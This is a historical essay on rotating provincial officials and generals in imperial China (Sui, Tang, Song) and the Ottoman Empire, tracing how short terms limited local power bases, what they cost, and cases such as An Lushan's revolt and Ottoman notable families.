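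Most of the warlords who divided the empire ruled places where they had not grown up. Yuan Shao took Ji province, and Liu Biao held Jing, on the middle Yangtze, for eighteen years. Both were outsiders, as the old rules required. One exception was Gongsun Du, a native of Liaodong in the far north-east. He received its governorship in 189, and his family kept it until 238. Local roots may have helped the Gongsun last longer than most of their rivals, but distance probably helped as much.

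### The Sui puts local posts under the centre

The home ban loosened over the next four centuries. Rulers in the north often let powerful families govern their own districts, sometimes for generations, because those families already controlled the villages and could raise troops.

Emperor Wen, who founded the Sui dynasty in 581 and reunited China in 589, abolished the commanderies in 583, leaving prefectures with counties below them. The commanderies had multiplied until some had hardly any people. The Ministry of Personnel in the capital now appointed every ranked official in the prefectures and counties, including the assistants whom Han governors had chosen for themselves. Prefects and magistrates served three years and their assistants four, with a review every year. In 594 Wen cut the assistants' term to three years and forbade them to serve a second term. The assistants, like their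 superiors, now came from outside the areas where they served.

This closed the gap left by the Han ban. It stopped outside governors from building a following by filling the posts beneath them, and local families from treating those posts as their own. The unranked clerks stayed because the offices needed people who knew where the files were.

The reform also increased paperwork. When the minister of personnel asked why his clerks could never keep up, the scholar Liu Xuan told him that prefectures had once received only a few officials from the capital and hired the rest themselves. Now the ministry handled every appointment and every record of an official's conduct. Liu said that officials documented everything because they expected someone to reopen their cases years later, and he quoted a proverb about old clerks dying with their files in their arms.

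Fixed terms for officials did not prevent the fall of the Sui dynasty. In 617, when the country was in revolt after three failed invasions of Korea, Li Yuan, the official in charge at Taiyuan in the north, raised an army and took the capital. He had held that post for at most two years. In 618 he founded the Tang dynasty.

### Frontier commands before An Lushan

The early Tang rotated soldiers as well as officials. Several hundred regiments of part-time soldiers farmed at home and took turns on guard duty, with those nearest the capital serving more often. For a campaign, the court sent a general from the capital and assigned him regiments. Afterwards the soldiers returned to their farms and the general returned to the capital, so neither had time to become dependent on the other.

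This worked badly by the early eighth century, when Tibetans, Turks and Khitans threatened the frontier almost continuously and farmers resented long tours far from their fields. From about 710 the court created military commissioners (*jiedushi*), each with a standing army and a section of the frontier to defend. In 737 it began recruiting soldiers who would serve permanently and could bring their families. By 742 there were ten frontier commands with about 490,000 men on paper, far more than the emperor had around the capital.

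The eleventh-century historian Sima Guang wrote that early Tang frontier commanders did not stay long in one post, hold a command from a distance, or hold several commands at once. Successful commanders often became chief ministers, so a commander could look forward to a career in the capital. According to Skaff's study of the frontier army, *Barbarians at the Gates?*, Tang rules limited higher-ranking officers to four years of duty in one place.

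Sima Guang dates the end of these habits to the reign of Emperor Xuanzong (712–756), who wanted conquests and left some commanders in place for more than ten years. The change was under way before Li Linfu became a chief minister in 734, but he removed what remained of the old restraint. In 747 he advised Xuanzong to give the frontier commands to non-Chinese generals, arguing that they were brave and had no faction at court. Historians usually suspect that he wanted to stop Chinese rivals from winning enough prestige in the field to challenge him, and Encyclopaedia Iranica's *An Lu-shan* gives this reason.

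When he gave this advice, Li Linfu may not have considered that a general who could never become chief minister had little reason to want to come home.

### How An Lushan built his base

An Lushan's father was Sogdian, from a Central Asian trading people, and his mother was Turkic. The Chinese histories give his home as Yingzhou, in the north-east. His first command, Pinglu, which he received in 742, had its headquarters there. The emperor added Fanyang, around modern Beijing, in 744 and Hedong, to the west of it, in 751. When An rebelled in December 755, he had held Pinglu for almost fourteen years and Fanyang for almost twelve, although the limit was four.

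He used the time to build a local power base. He formed a personal guard of about 8,000 men, many of them surrendered tribesmen, and treated them as adopted sons. Merchants traded on his behalf across the empire. In 754 he gained control of the government's horse pastures and quietly took the best animals. That year he also secured promotions for more than 2,500 of his officers, and early in 755 he replaced thirty-two Chinese commanders with non-Chinese ones.

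Skaff writes that the Tang government let its inspection system deteriorate and lost the ability to monitor the frontier army. In 755 Xuanzong sent a eunuch to see whether An Lushan was loyal, but the eunuch took a bribe and reported that he was.

Politics in the capital then made An Lushan's position unsafe. Li Linfu died at the start of 753, and Yang Guozhong, a cousin of Emperor Xuanzong's favourite consort, took over as chief minister and became An Lushan's enemy. In 754 Xuanzong considered giving An Lushan the title of chief minister as well, but Yang objected that An could barely read. In 755 Yang backed a plan to summon An to the capital with that title and divide his three commands among three other men. Xuanzong had the order drafted but did not send it. An Lushan marched before the end of the year, claiming to have a secret order to remove Yang, and took Luoyang, the eastern capital,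 within about five weeks. In the summer of 756 his army took the main capital, Chang'an.

### How far long tenure explains the revolt

The historian Edwin Pulleyblank thought the 747 decision to put non-Chinese generals in charge did more than anything else to prepare the way for the rebellion. Skaff disagrees, finding from tomb excavations and epitaphs that the frontier army was a mixture of Chinese and non-Chinese long before the revolt, and that both sides fielded mixed forces during it. He blames An Lushan's multiple commands, the ignored four-year limit and the failure of inspection.

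The before-and-after comparison partly supports him. While commanders moved often and held one army each, none marched on the capital. But permanent frontier commands had existed only since about 710, so the earlier period is short. The soldiers also became permanent in the same decades as their commanders, and an army that never goes home may become dangerous whoever leads it. Comparing other generals of the 740s and 750s helps separate these causes.

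| Commander | Commands | Soldiers on paper | Longest time in one command | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Lushan | Pinglu from 742, Fanyang from 744, Hedong from 751 | About 184,000 | Almost fourteen years | Rebelled in 755 |
| Wang Zhongsi | Four northern and western commands together, 746–747 | About 268,000 | Five or six years | Gave up two commands and obeyed a recall in 747 |
| Geshu Han | Longyou from 747, Hexi from 753 | About 148,000 | About eight years | Fought against An Lushan in 756 |

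Wang Zhongsi commanded more soldiers than An Lushan ever did and did not rebel, so holding several commands cannot have been enough to cause a revolt. Wang also had closer ties to the throne, having grown up in the palace after his father died in battle. Geshu Han was non-Chinese and had stayed in his post for twice the legal limit, yet he remained loyal until the rebels captured him. Three generals are too few to settle why An Lushan rebelled, but he combined the longest tenure, a base in his home region and a powerful enemy at court. A strict four-year limit would have moved him out of Pinglu in 746 and Fanyang in 748, before he had Hedong, the horses or the promotions. By 755, ordering him to move was more likely to start the revolt than prevent it.

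### Hebei after the rebellion

The Tang survived by bargaining with rebel generals. As the rebellion collapsed in 762 and 763, the court let several of them keep their provinces in Hebei, the plain north of the Yellow River, if they changed sides. One surrendered five prefectures, received the new name Li Baochen and became the first governor of a province called Chengde. *唐代成德軍節度使之變動* (張 2004), a study of that province, describes what happened when he died in 781, after some nineteen years in power.

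His son asked to succeed him. Emperor Dezong refused, and several governors who hoped to leave their own provinces to their sons went to war with him. In 783, troops on their way to the fighting mutinied in Chang'an over bad rations and drove the emperor out. Dezong pardoned most of the rebels the next year. After that, the court generally confirmed Hebei's governors, whether they had inherited or seized the post. One family held neighbouring Weibo for nearly fifty years, and another held Chengde from 821 to 921. Both provinces kept most of their taxes and chose their own officials.

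The governors were not fully secure either. The first governor of Weibo had picked about 10,000 of the strongest men as his guard. Their sons inherited their places, and in the ninth century the guard repeatedly killed governors and installed new ones. Like the legions on the Rhine in 69, these soldiers stayed longer than their commanders.

張 warns against historians' traditional treatment of Hebei as a single bloc. The fighting after 781 split Chengde, and the two small provinces that broke away were later loyal to the court. They lay among stronger neighbours, so they probably needed the court's protection.

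Outside Hebei and a few other places, emperors kept rotating their governors, who mostly sent in their taxes and left their posts when ordered. This obedience may not have resulted from rotation, because the court rotated governors where it was already strong enough to do so. In 819, after winning several wars, the court also put troops stationed outside a governor's headquarters under the command of local prefects. This left many governors with smaller armies, though the court lost control of Hebei again within three years.

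### The Song separates generals from soldiers

The Tang fell in 907, and five short dynasties ruled the north over the next fifty-three years. Their emperors were mostly generals or the sons of generals. In 960 Zhao Kuangyin, commander of the palace army, set out to meet a reported invasion. Outside the capital, Kaifeng, his soldiers draped a yellow robe over him and declared him emperor. He became Taizu, the first ruler of the Song, and spent much of his reign trying to stop anyone else from taking the throne the same way.

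He began with the leading generals who had helped him. In a well-known story, which later writers may have embellished, he told them over wine that their soldiers might one day force a yellow robe on them too. They understood the warning and resigned the next day in exchange for land and money.

In the provinces he gradually replaced military governors with civil officials from the capital. Song prefects were formally on temporary assignment to "manage the affairs" of a prefecture, usually for three years, though many left sooner. From 963 the court added a second official, the controller (*tongpan*), who had to countersign the prefect's orders and could report on him directly to the throne. Some controllers reminded prefects that the court had sent them to keep watch. Qian Kun, an official who loved crabs, said he would take any prefecture that had crabs and no controller. From the mid-960s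 prefectures also had to send the capital whatever revenue remained after local expenses.

Taizu then divided control of the army. The Bureau of Military Affairs could order troops to move but did not lead them, while the commands that trained the troops could not deploy them. A commander who moved soldiers without matching tallies from the Bureau broke the law. Officers picked the best men from provincial garrisons for the imperial army, and the court kept about half of that army in and around Kaifeng.

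The other half served on the frontier and in the prefectures, usually for three years, then changed places with troops from the capital. A battalion travelled with its junior officers but without the general who would lead it in battle, who might first meet it at the frontier. Song writers described the system as soldiers without a constant commander and commanders without constant soldiers. Rotation also kept the men used to hardship and shared out the unpleasant postings.

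Taizu made exceptions to these rules on the northern and western frontiers, where he left more than a dozen generals in place, some for well over ten years. Li Hanchao guarded one stretch of the northern border for about seventeen years. These men could spend local trade revenue on their soldiers and recruit as they liked. In exchange, they had small forces, and their families lived in the capital, where Taizu treated them generously.

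### What the system prevented

From 960 to 1127, when the Song lost the north, no sitting prefect or senior general turned a province into a state of his own or marched on the capital. Soldiers did mutiny and seize Chengdu, in Sichuan, in 1000, and in 1047 a low-ranking officer named Wang Ze held the northern city of Beizhou for about two months. The leaders of these mutinies had little authority beyond their own city, and the court put both mutinies down. This was an impressive change after two centuries of rebellious governors, but it was due to the whole system, including the army at Kaifeng and the central control of money.

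The Song did lose one province by trying to remove an entrenched ruler. A Tangut family had governed five prefectures in the north-west for a century. In 982 its head gave up the territory and came to court, and the Song began moving his relatives to the capital. A cousin, Li Jiqian, fled into the steppe and raised a revolt. His grandson declared himself emperor of a separate state, Xi Xia, in 1038. The court let the nearby Zhe family keep the prefecture of Fuzhou from generation to generation, and the family fought the Tanguts loyally for as long as the Song held the north.

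### What it cost

Wang Yucheng, who served as prefect of several towns in the 990s, described the result inland. In a memorial of 1000 he said that prefectures in the Huai and Yangtze region had pulled down their walls and given up their weapons more than twenty years earlier. Large prefectures gave their prefect twenty attendants and small ones fifteen. Wang wrote that the prefect was a chief official in name but really a traveller passing through. At Yangzhou, supposedly a major stronghold, four or five in every ten bows and crossbows broke when the men drew them.

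The emperors also tried to direct battles from the capital. Taizong, Taizu's brother and successor, gave his generals diagrams showing how to arrange their troops. At Mancheng in 979, they were supposed to form eight separate groups a hundred paces apart. The generals saw that the large Khitan army facing them would destroy the groups one at a time. They hesitated to disobey until one of them offered to take the blame, then formed two lines and won.

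The rotated army had its worst test against Xi Xia, which defeated the Song in three large battles between 1040 and 1042. At Haoshuichuan in 1041, the general Ren Fu chased a retreating enemy into an ambush and died with thousands of his men. The official history says he had received his command on the eve of the fighting and had not trained or looked after his soldiers. It also blames him for splitting his force in pursuit of an easy victory, a mistake that a general who knew his troops might also have made.

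Fan Zhongyan, a civil official, took charge of the frontier city of Yanzhou in 1040 and found that its officers went out to fight in order of rank, the most junior first, however large the enemy force. He divided the garrison of 18,000 into six groups of 3,000, gave each to one commander to train, and sent out as many as the situation required. This kept soldiers and officers together, which the rotation system had deliberately avoided.

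### Permanent commanders in the 1070s

Wang Anshi, chief councillor under Emperor Shenzong, spread this practice across the empire. He was in office from 1069 to 1074 and again in 1075–1076, and his reforms covered finance, the training of officials and the organisation of the army, according to *Wang Anshi Introduces Bureaucratic Reforms* (Blaylock, 2022). In 1074 the government began grouping troops into permanent commands (*jiang*), typically of about 3,000 men, each with a general who trained it in peacetime and led it in war. Regular rotation to the frontier largely ended, and by 1081 there were ninety-two commands.

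The reformers wanted generals and their soldiers to know each other, and Shenzong wanted an army that could defeat Xi Xia. Another motive was the expense of moving whole units across the empire every few years.

Sima Guang, who had praised short postings for Tang generals, led the opposition. After Shenzong died in 1085, he asked the court to abolish the new commands. He complained that prefects no longer controlled the soldiers in their own towns and that troops who never moved had grown idle, but most of the commands survived.

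They did not bring quick success. In 1081 five Song armies invaded Xi Xia but failed to take its main cities, largely because they ran out of food. The next year the Tanguts destroyed a new Song fortress at Yongle, killing many people. The Song did better in the late 1090s by building forts and advancing slowly. Unfamiliar commanders had probably been a handicap in 1041, but armies with familiar commanders were still hard to supply in dry country.

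The reform is also a test of whether rotation had kept the generals loyal. From 1074 soldiers and commanders stayed together, but the court still controlled pay, promotion and troop movements. No general turned his command into a private province in the next fifty years. These controls and the small size of each command seem to have been enough to keep generals loyal without rotation.

### Why the Song lost the north

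The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria who founded the Jin dynasty, took Kaifeng in 1127 and captured the emperor. Later in the twelfth century, the philosopher Zhu Xi blamed the reforms of the founding Song emperors. Afraid of another age of military governors, they had taken soldiers, money and the power to reward and punish away from the prefectures. As a result, he argued, everything collapsed wherever the enemy cavalry passed. Many modern historians have explained Song military weakness in general in a similar way.

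The disarming of the prefectures is easier to blame for the Song defeat than rotation is. Regular rotation had ended fifty years before the Jurchen invaded, so it cannot directly explain the defeat. Not every city collapsed, and Taiyuan held out for more than eight months.

Other historians put more weight on geography and horses. The Song never held the mountain passes north of modern Beijing, and only a flat plain lay between those mountains and Kaifeng. The Khitan had acquired the passes after 936, when an emperor ordered Shi Jingtang, the governor of Hedong, to move to another province. Shi rebelled instead and promised the Khitan sixteen prefectures for their help. A transfer meant to weaken a dangerous governor led to the loss of the frontier that the Song later needed. Foreign powers also held the best horse pastures. The Tang had kept some 700,000 horses at its peak in the 660s, while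 the Song had to buy many of its horses from Tibetan and other traders.

Military spending is harder to separate from the security rules. The army grew from about 380,000 men in the 970s to more than 1.2 million in the 1040s, and one official in the 1060s estimated that it consumed five-sixths of government spending. Much of this money went on defending a long border with few horses, but keeping a second large army at Kaifeng to deter the one on the border, and marching troops between them, added to the cost. Long peace also weakened the army, and most Song soldiers had never fought a war when Xi Xia attacked. On balance, the rules against local power made the Song army clumsier and more expensive, but its worst disadvantages came from geography and would have remained under any system of appointments.

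After 1127 the court, now in the south, could no longer risk keeping soldiers and generals apart. Its best armies took their commanders' names, such as the Yue family army, led by Yue Fei. In 1141, as peace approached, Emperor Gaozong removed Yue Fei and two other leading generals from their troops by promoting them to the Bureau of Military Affairs. They accepted, and within a year the government had Yue Fei killed on a charge of treason.

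In Sichuan, far from the court, the Wu family commanded a large share of the frontier troops for three generations. When the second-generation commander, Wu Ting, died in 1193, the government kept his son, Wu Xi, away from the province. Wu Xi bribed his way back in 1201 and took over his family's old army. In the winter of 1206–1207 he defected to the Jin, who made him king of Shu, the old name for Sichuan. Local officials and officers killed him after forty-one days.

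## Ottoman rotation of governors, cavalrymen and judges, and the rise of those who stayed

While the Song rotated soldiers to keep them apart from their generals, the Ottoman sultans rotated nearly everyone who acted for them in the provinces, including judges and the cavalrymen who collected taxes in the villages. By the mid-sixteenth century, their empire included the Balkans, Anatolia (the Asian part of modern Turkey) and most of the Arab lands. *In Different Times* (Barkey 1996) argues that this movement, which can look like disorder, helped the sultans control their officials between 1550 and 1650.

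### Land that officials could not inherit

According to Barkey, the state owned about 87 percent of the land at the height of Ottoman power. Peasant families had a hereditary right to farm it and paid taxes, mostly in kind. The sultan granted each cavalryman the right to collect and keep the taxes of certain villages. The cavalryman lived in the area and had to serve on campaign, bringing armed followers if his grant was large. These grants, called timars, supported most of the provincial army.

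State ownership of land made it easy to move these men. A cavalryman had a right to income but no estate, so the government could reassign his villages without confiscating any property, and the peasants stayed and paid the next man. The sultans had to work to preserve this system. Under the Seljuks, earlier rulers of Anatolia, similar grants had become hereditary as the central government weakened. Mehmed II (1451–1481) turned private land into state land to have more timars to grant. Old landowning families resisted, and his successor gave in to them, but Selim I (1512–1520) resumed the policy.

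Some families were too strong to dispossess. The government split the revenue of certain estates with some of them, and let other families keep their land if they sent men to the army. It also did not introduce timars everywhere it conquered. *Institutional Change and the Longevity of the Ottoman Empire, 1500–1800* (Pamuk 2004) reports that the Ottomans left existing land arrangements largely alone in eastern Anatolia, Iraq, Egypt, Yemen and North Africa.

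A cavalryman who lost his timar was still supposed to go to war, where he could earn a better one. If he did well, he received an order from the sultan entitling him to a new grant, but he had to find the vacancy himself. Many men gave presents or bribes to speed up the search. The wait lasted three to seven years, after which a man without a timar became a commoner again. Many cavalrymen nevertheless chose to rotate because the next timar might be larger, as it often was while the empire was growing.

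Barkey sampled registers of timar grants from 1572, 1576 and 1582 and found that an average of 45 percent of officials rotated. This may overstate the turnover, since a register of grants would tend to miss men who kept the same villages. Barkey also warns that nobody has reliable figures for the whole empire on how many timars rotated and how many passed from father to son.

### Governors who stayed a year

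A district governor (*sancakbeyi*) led the cavalrymen of his district to war, and a governor-general (*beylerbeyi*) ran a province of several districts. In *The Sultan's Servants* (1983), the historian Metin Kunt used the government's appointment books to work out how long they served. Abu-el-Haj's hostile review, *Metin Kunt, The Sultan's Servants* (1986), quotes Kunt's finding that around 1570 the government already dismissed 70 percent of district governors within three years.

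Terms then became much shorter. *Ruus Defterlerine Göre XVI. Yüzyılda Osmanlı Eyalet Teşkilatı ve Gelişimi* (Aydın and Günalan 2011), a study of sixteenth-century appointment registers, cites Kunt's figures for governors-general. The share who stayed in a province for more than three years fell from 30.8 percent between 1568 and 1574 to 6.7 percent between 1578 and 1588. By the seventeenth century the average term was about one year. Barkey reports that in the 1630s close to 60 percent of governors-general lost their posts within a year of appointment.

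Kunt found that district governors tended to move around within one region despite their short terms, so a man could keep up with people he had met in earlier posts. A governor also took his household with him, including slaves who owed their careers to him. Aydın and Günalan describe governors who bought slaves and trained them in residences that copied the sultan's palace. In 1554 one district governor's agent brought back thirty-five captives from Caffa, in the Crimea.

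Under Süleyman I (1520–1566), the government also limited this kind of following by taking away high provincial officials' power to grant timars, which had let them reward supporters with state revenue. After that, a governor had to support most of his men from his own income, and he could go months without any. Governors-general usually received some other revenue between posts and a new appointment fairly soon, but district governors waited longer and longer for their next post.

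### Judges in the queue

The third group, the judges (*kadis*), had no troops. They applied Islamic law and the sultan's decrees, and supervised market prices and charitable foundations. Barkey thinks they worried the government because their authority came partly from religion, and because a judge who settled disputes between peasants and officials could become the peasants' trusted ally.

In the sixteenth century a judge usually served about three years. The government later cut this to two years, then twenty months, and by the eighteenth century to eighteen months. Between posts judges were unpaid, and were supposed to live in Istanbul and attend a weekly council for further training. *Judiciary and Wealth in the Ottoman Empire, 1689–1843* (Dörtok Abacı, Akiba and colleagues, 2022) reports an average wait of fifty-one months in Anatolia in the first half of the eighteenth century. In the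 Balkans most judges waited between twenty-five and sixty months, and only 36 of 3,048 appointments went to men who had waited less than twenty months.

The main reason was that the religious schools produced far more candidates than there were courts. According to an imperial order from around 1800, the judges' hierarchy had 5,000 to 6,000 men for at most about a thousand posts.

If *N* men share *P* posts and each term lasts *T* months, a man waits on average *T(N/P − 1)* months between terms. With five men for every post, he waits twelve years between three-year terms or six years between eighteen-month terms, and either way he works for a fifth of his career. Halving the term gave nobody more work, but it brought the next job sooner and kept more men hopeful, while the towns had to get used to a new judge twice as often. With an eighteen-month term, the average wait of fifty-one months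 in Anatolia implies only about 3.8 men per post, probably because many men in the hierarchy had stopped looking for one.

### Barkey's case for rotation

A peasant who spent his life in one village might deal with a dozen cavalrymen and even more judges. In Barkey's account, none of them stayed long enough to acquire clients. The cavalryman was often away at war, and when home he took what he could and put little back into the village. Peasants therefore had good reason to dislike him and none to follow him into a rebellion. Court records contain many complaints from both peasants and landholders, but Barkey finds that the two groups seldom acted together.

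Barkey contrasts this with France, where hereditary nobles and their peasants sometimes rose together against the crown. Uncertainty about the length of a posting added to the effect, because an official who behaved well might be allowed to stay longer. Every official depended on Istanbul for his next post, and competed for it with the colleagues he would have needed as allies.

The comparison with France suggests that rotation mattered, but it was only one of many differences between the two. French nobles owned land and castles, and many had their own courts and tenants. An Ottoman cavalryman with a few villages would have been a weak rebel leader even if he had stayed for life. Barkey gives state ownership of land as much credit as rotation, and their effects are hard to separate because the timar system combined them.

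### Too many men for too few posts

Rotation may have had little to do with control at first. Barkey accepts that it grew out of a shortage of posts, and that it saved money because the treasury did not have to support every official all the time. On this view, the sultans were sharing out a limited number of jobs and discovered the political benefits later.

The judges fit the job-sharing explanation best. Their terms shrank as the number of candidates grew, and an order of 1597 made new candidates wait three years before a first appointment. There is no sign that judges had become more dangerous in the meantime.

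It is harder to tell why governors served short terms. The most powerful of them, the governors-general, had the shortest terms, which suggests that the court feared them. But Kunt also found a surplus of candidates for governorships, partly because men from the palace were taking more of these posts. Süleyman's decision to stop governors from granting timars is better evidence of deliberate control, because it created no jobs and so can't be explained by the surplus. However, Barkey notes that the historian Douglas Howard does not think the decision necessarily meant centralisation.

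Abu-el-Haj suggests a third explanation, that governors came and went quickly because provincial administration was becoming less important. By the end of the seventeenth century some palace graduates were turning down provincial appointments. This may be right for the later period, but it is less convincing for the 1620s and 1630s, when governors still commanded armies and some used them against the government.

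Barkey's argument could hold even if the sultans did not plan rotation as a means of control. A rule that began as a way to share out jobs could still have kept officials from forming local ties.

### Rebels with and without roots

A series of revolts in Anatolia, the largest between about 1596 and 1610, is the hardest test of the argument. The Ottomans called the rebels Celalis, after the leader of an earlier rising. Their bands burned villages and towns, and so many peasants fled that contemporaries called the exodus the Great Flight.

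Historians disagree about who the rebels were. Abu-el-Haj, summarising Kunt, mentions massive peasant-led rebellions, while Barkey sees mainly mercenaries. The wars against the Habsburgs and Persia required infantry with muskets, so the state and its governors hired landless peasants, then dismissed them when the campaign ended. Many lived by robbery until the next war. Their leaders wanted government posts and often got them. Deli Hasan, who had led the rebels after his brother's death, became governor of Bosnia in 1603 and took thousands of his men to fight in Hungary, where many died. The government had him killed a few years later.

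If Barkey is right about the rebels' aims, the Celalis do not contradict the claim that rotation prevented alliances between officials and peasants. But rotation may have helped to supply the rebels. Barkey lists members of governors' retinues and students from the religious schools among those who became bandits. A governor who lost his post could no longer pay all his soldiers, and the students were waiting for jobs that did not exist. After a battle in Hungary in 1596, the grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister) also struck many absent cavalrymen off the rolls, and some of them joined the revolts.

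Canbuladoğlu Ali Pasha had the local roots that rotation was meant to prevent. He came from a Kurdish family that had governed Kilis, north of Aleppo, for decades, though Barkey calls him a bandit chieftain. In 1605 an Ottoman commander executed Ali's uncle, the governor of Aleppo, for arriving late to a campaign against Persia. Ali raised an army, took over much of Syria and made a treaty with the Grand Duke of Tuscany. While bargaining with the government, he offered more than 16,000 men for the Persian war and asked for fourteen high posts for himself and his followers. The grand vizier defeated him in 1607. The sultan pardoned him and made him governor of Temesvár, in what is now western Romania, where he had no relatives or followers. The government executed him a few years later.

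Abaza Mehmed Pasha had no such roots. He came from the Caucasus, had once served as Canbuladoğlu Ali's treasurer, and had governed Erzurum, in eastern Anatolia, for a few years at most when he rebelled in 1622. The janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, had just murdered Osman II, and Abaza said he was avenging him. He drove the janissaries out of Erzurum and marched across Anatolia. He was defeated in 1624, but the government let him keep the province, and he rebelled again in 1627. When he surrendered the next year, the sultan moved him to Bosnia.

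In 1658 a different Abaza, Hasan Pasha, led a revolt that many other governors joined to demand the grand vizier's dismissal. Rotation should have made such an alliance among high officials difficult. Kunt writes that the state needed all its resources to defeat the revolt.

Canbuladoğlu Ali's revolt supports Barkey's argument, because it started in one of the places where the Ottomans had allowed a family to stay. The two Abazas count against the wider claim that rotation kept officials from conspiring. Like several of the Roman rebels, they relied on soldiers and on anger at events in the capital, and needed few friends in their provinces. Still, none of the three founded a lasting state, and sending a defeated rebel to the other end of the empire seems to have worked well.

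### What short postings cost

An official who served for a year and might then go several years without pay had to save money quickly. Barkey describes landholders who extracted as much as they could from their villages and judges who took bribes before their terms ended. The seventeenth-century traveller Evliya Çelebi noted, as if it were routine, that a certain judgeship brought in one sum a year "in justice" and twice as much "in injustice".

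The judges' estates suggest that few of them grew rich this way. Dörtok Abacı and colleagues studied inventories of what judges left when they died and found moderate to modest wealth. Judges in the most prestigious courts owned more than ordinary judges, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once debts were subtracted. Many had borrowed heavily to get through the years without a post.

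Rotation only partly explains the high court fees. Judges lived on these fees, and the official rates did not rise between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, while prices increased several-fold. A judge who charged the legal rate would have struggled even with a permanent post. Some eighteenth-century accusations of corruption also came from powerful local families whom the judge had opposed.

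Contemporaries asked for longer terms. One text that Barkey quotes says governors-general should have long appointments, because men without secure positions are liable to act unjustly. Tiberius had made a similar case with his story about the flies. Koçi Bey, a palace official who advised Sultan Murad IV in the 1630s, said that governors had once stayed for twenty or thirty years and lost their posts only for a proven offence.

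Abu-el-Haj warns against taking Koçi Bey at his word. Koçi Bey wrote for a faction that had lost influence and wanted it back, and he had never seen the golden age he described. Kunt's figures support this warning, since most district governors around 1570 were already leaving their posts within three years. Governors-general served much longer early in the empire, however, so Koçi Bey may have been exaggerating a real change.

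Most governors of Constantine, in eastern Algeria, came from outside the region, but the usual three-year limit had little effect there. Sanders (2019), in *Dependent Power*, lists eight governors between 1567 and 1672, who served thirteen years each on average. Their names suggest that the post passed from a father to two of his sons.

Sanders argues that governors in Constantine lasted if they married into powerful local families, although Ottoman rules discouraged such marriages. In the six years before 1713, several governors held office so briefly that historians know little more than their names, and mountain tribes were in open revolt. The next governor, Kelian Hussein, lost his first battle against the tribes but did much better after marrying into one of them. It is hard to tell whether such marriages kept governors in office, because a man who survives in office has more time to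 find a well-connected wife. The province stayed Ottoman until the French took it in 1837, so long tenure and local marriages did not lead it to break away.

### Deputies and life-term tax farms

As with the clerks in Chinese government offices, short postings gave power to the people who stayed behind. In the courts these were often deputy judges, or *naibs*. From the end of the seventeenth century, many judges stopped travelling to their posts and sent a deputy, who shared the fees with them. The government also assigned some courts to old, sick or well-connected members of the hierarchy as a kind of pension. In *Farming out judicial offices in the Ottoman Empire, c. 1750–1839*, Akiba (2023) describes how the judiciary turned into a system for allocating income. Judges still rotated on paper, but deputies increasingly heard the cases. In *From Kadı to Naib*, Akiba (2005) notes that a naib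 always presided in court in the late Ottoman period.

Governors came to rely on local men to represent them and collect revenue, because they were often on campaign or between posts. Kunt argues that this helped create the powerful provincial notables, or *ayan*, of the eighteenth century. Abu-el-Haj replies that the Ottomans had always needed local elites to run a province. Both may be right, since short terms would have made governors more dependent on established local families.

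The timar system was meanwhile disappearing, mainly because of changes in warfare. Muskets made the provincial cavalry less useful, and the central government needed cash to pay a larger standing army. It therefore auctioned tax farms, the rights to collect a district's taxes. The buyer kept whatever he collected beyond what he paid the government. Contracts originally ran for one to five years, with the drawbacks of a short term.

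In 1695 the government began to sell tax farms for life. The buyer of such a contract, called a *malikane*, paid a large sum at the start and a smaller one every year. Officials said that a man who held a district for life would look after its peasants. Pamuk thinks the real purpose was to borrow against future taxes. Buyers often divided their contracts among subcontractors, so peasants might still have faced collectors who wanted to collect as much as they could quickly.

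Pamuk estimates that in the eighteenth century 1,000 to 2,000 people in Istanbul and another 5,000 to 10,000 in the provinces controlled most of the state's revenue through these contracts. Many provincial holders passed their shares on to their children, and the government found it hard to recover a contract after the holder's death. This cost the treasury money and gave local families the secure income that rotation had denied to the cavalrymen. But that income depended on a contract with the sultan, which they would lose if the empire collapsed. In Pamuk's view, this shared interest explains how Istanbul kept some control over the provinces long after its military power there had faded.

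### Mosul, Damascus and Ioannina

The Jalilis of Mosul, in northern Iraq, grew rich supplying the Ottoman army in its wars with Persia. A member of the family first became governor in 1726, and Jalilis held the post for most of the next 108 years. The sultan still made short appointments and sometimes sent a Jalili to another province or an outsider to Mosul, but he usually went back to appointing Jalilis there. Having a local governor helped him in 1743, when the Persian ruler Nadir Shah besieged the city. Husayn Pasha al-Jalili organised the defence, and the townspeople held out until the Persians left. A governor who had arrived from Istanbul that year would probably have found it harder to rally them.

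The Azms came from central Syria, where they held valuable tax farms, and first governed Damascus in 1725. The governor's most important duty was to lead the yearly pilgrimage caravan to Mecca, which meant negotiating with the Bedouin tribes along the road. Asad Pasha al-Azm did this successfully for fourteen years from 1743. Early in 1757 the government transferred him to Aleppo. That autumn Bedouin destroyed the returning caravan, led by his inexperienced successor, and thousands of pilgrims died.

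The disaster appears to show the harm rotation could do, though some people at the time suspected that Asad, then in Aleppo, had encouraged the attack. If he did, his contacts with the tribes had made him dangerous as well as useful. The government executed him in 1758 and confiscated his fortune. It could still remove the strongest governor in Syria with a written order, and it later appointed other members of his family to the same post.

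Ali Pasha of Ioannina was much more independent. An Albanian who had been a bandit in his youth, he took control of Ioannina, in north-western Greece, in the late 1780s. By the 1800s he and his sons governed much of Albania and mainland Greece, and he dealt directly with Britain and France. But he still sent troops for the sultan's wars and never declared independence. For more than thirty years, sultans found it easier to confirm him in office than to fight him.

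### Rivals or partners of the state

In *Partners of the Empire*, Yaycioglu describes families like these as entrepreneurs who supplied the state with soldiers, taxes and administration under formal or informal contracts, whereas older histories usually treated them as a sign of Ottoman decline. The contracts gave the notables little protection, because the government could still take their property or kill them.

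In the summer of 1808 Mustafa Bayraktar, a leading notable, marched on Istanbul and put Mahmud II on the throne. A group of notables and reforming officials then tried to make relations between the notables and the sultan more stable. Their Deed of Alliance promised the notables security, and the notables promised to support the sultan and his military reforms. Within weeks Bayraktar died in a janissary revolt, and the agreement had little effect. Yaycioglu regards it as a serious attempt to rebuild the empire as a partnership.

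Koh (2025), in *The Quandary of Proliferating Intermediaries*, argues that a government with many middlemen is not necessarily weak. Every empire of this size depended on them, and provincial officials had always made many decisions without Istanbul. Koh also notes that the central bureaucracy grew from 50 clerks and 23 apprentices in the sixteenth century to at least 50,000 men in the nineteenth. Much of that growth came late, however, so the figures are little help in judging how strong the government was when the Azms and Jalilis were at their height.

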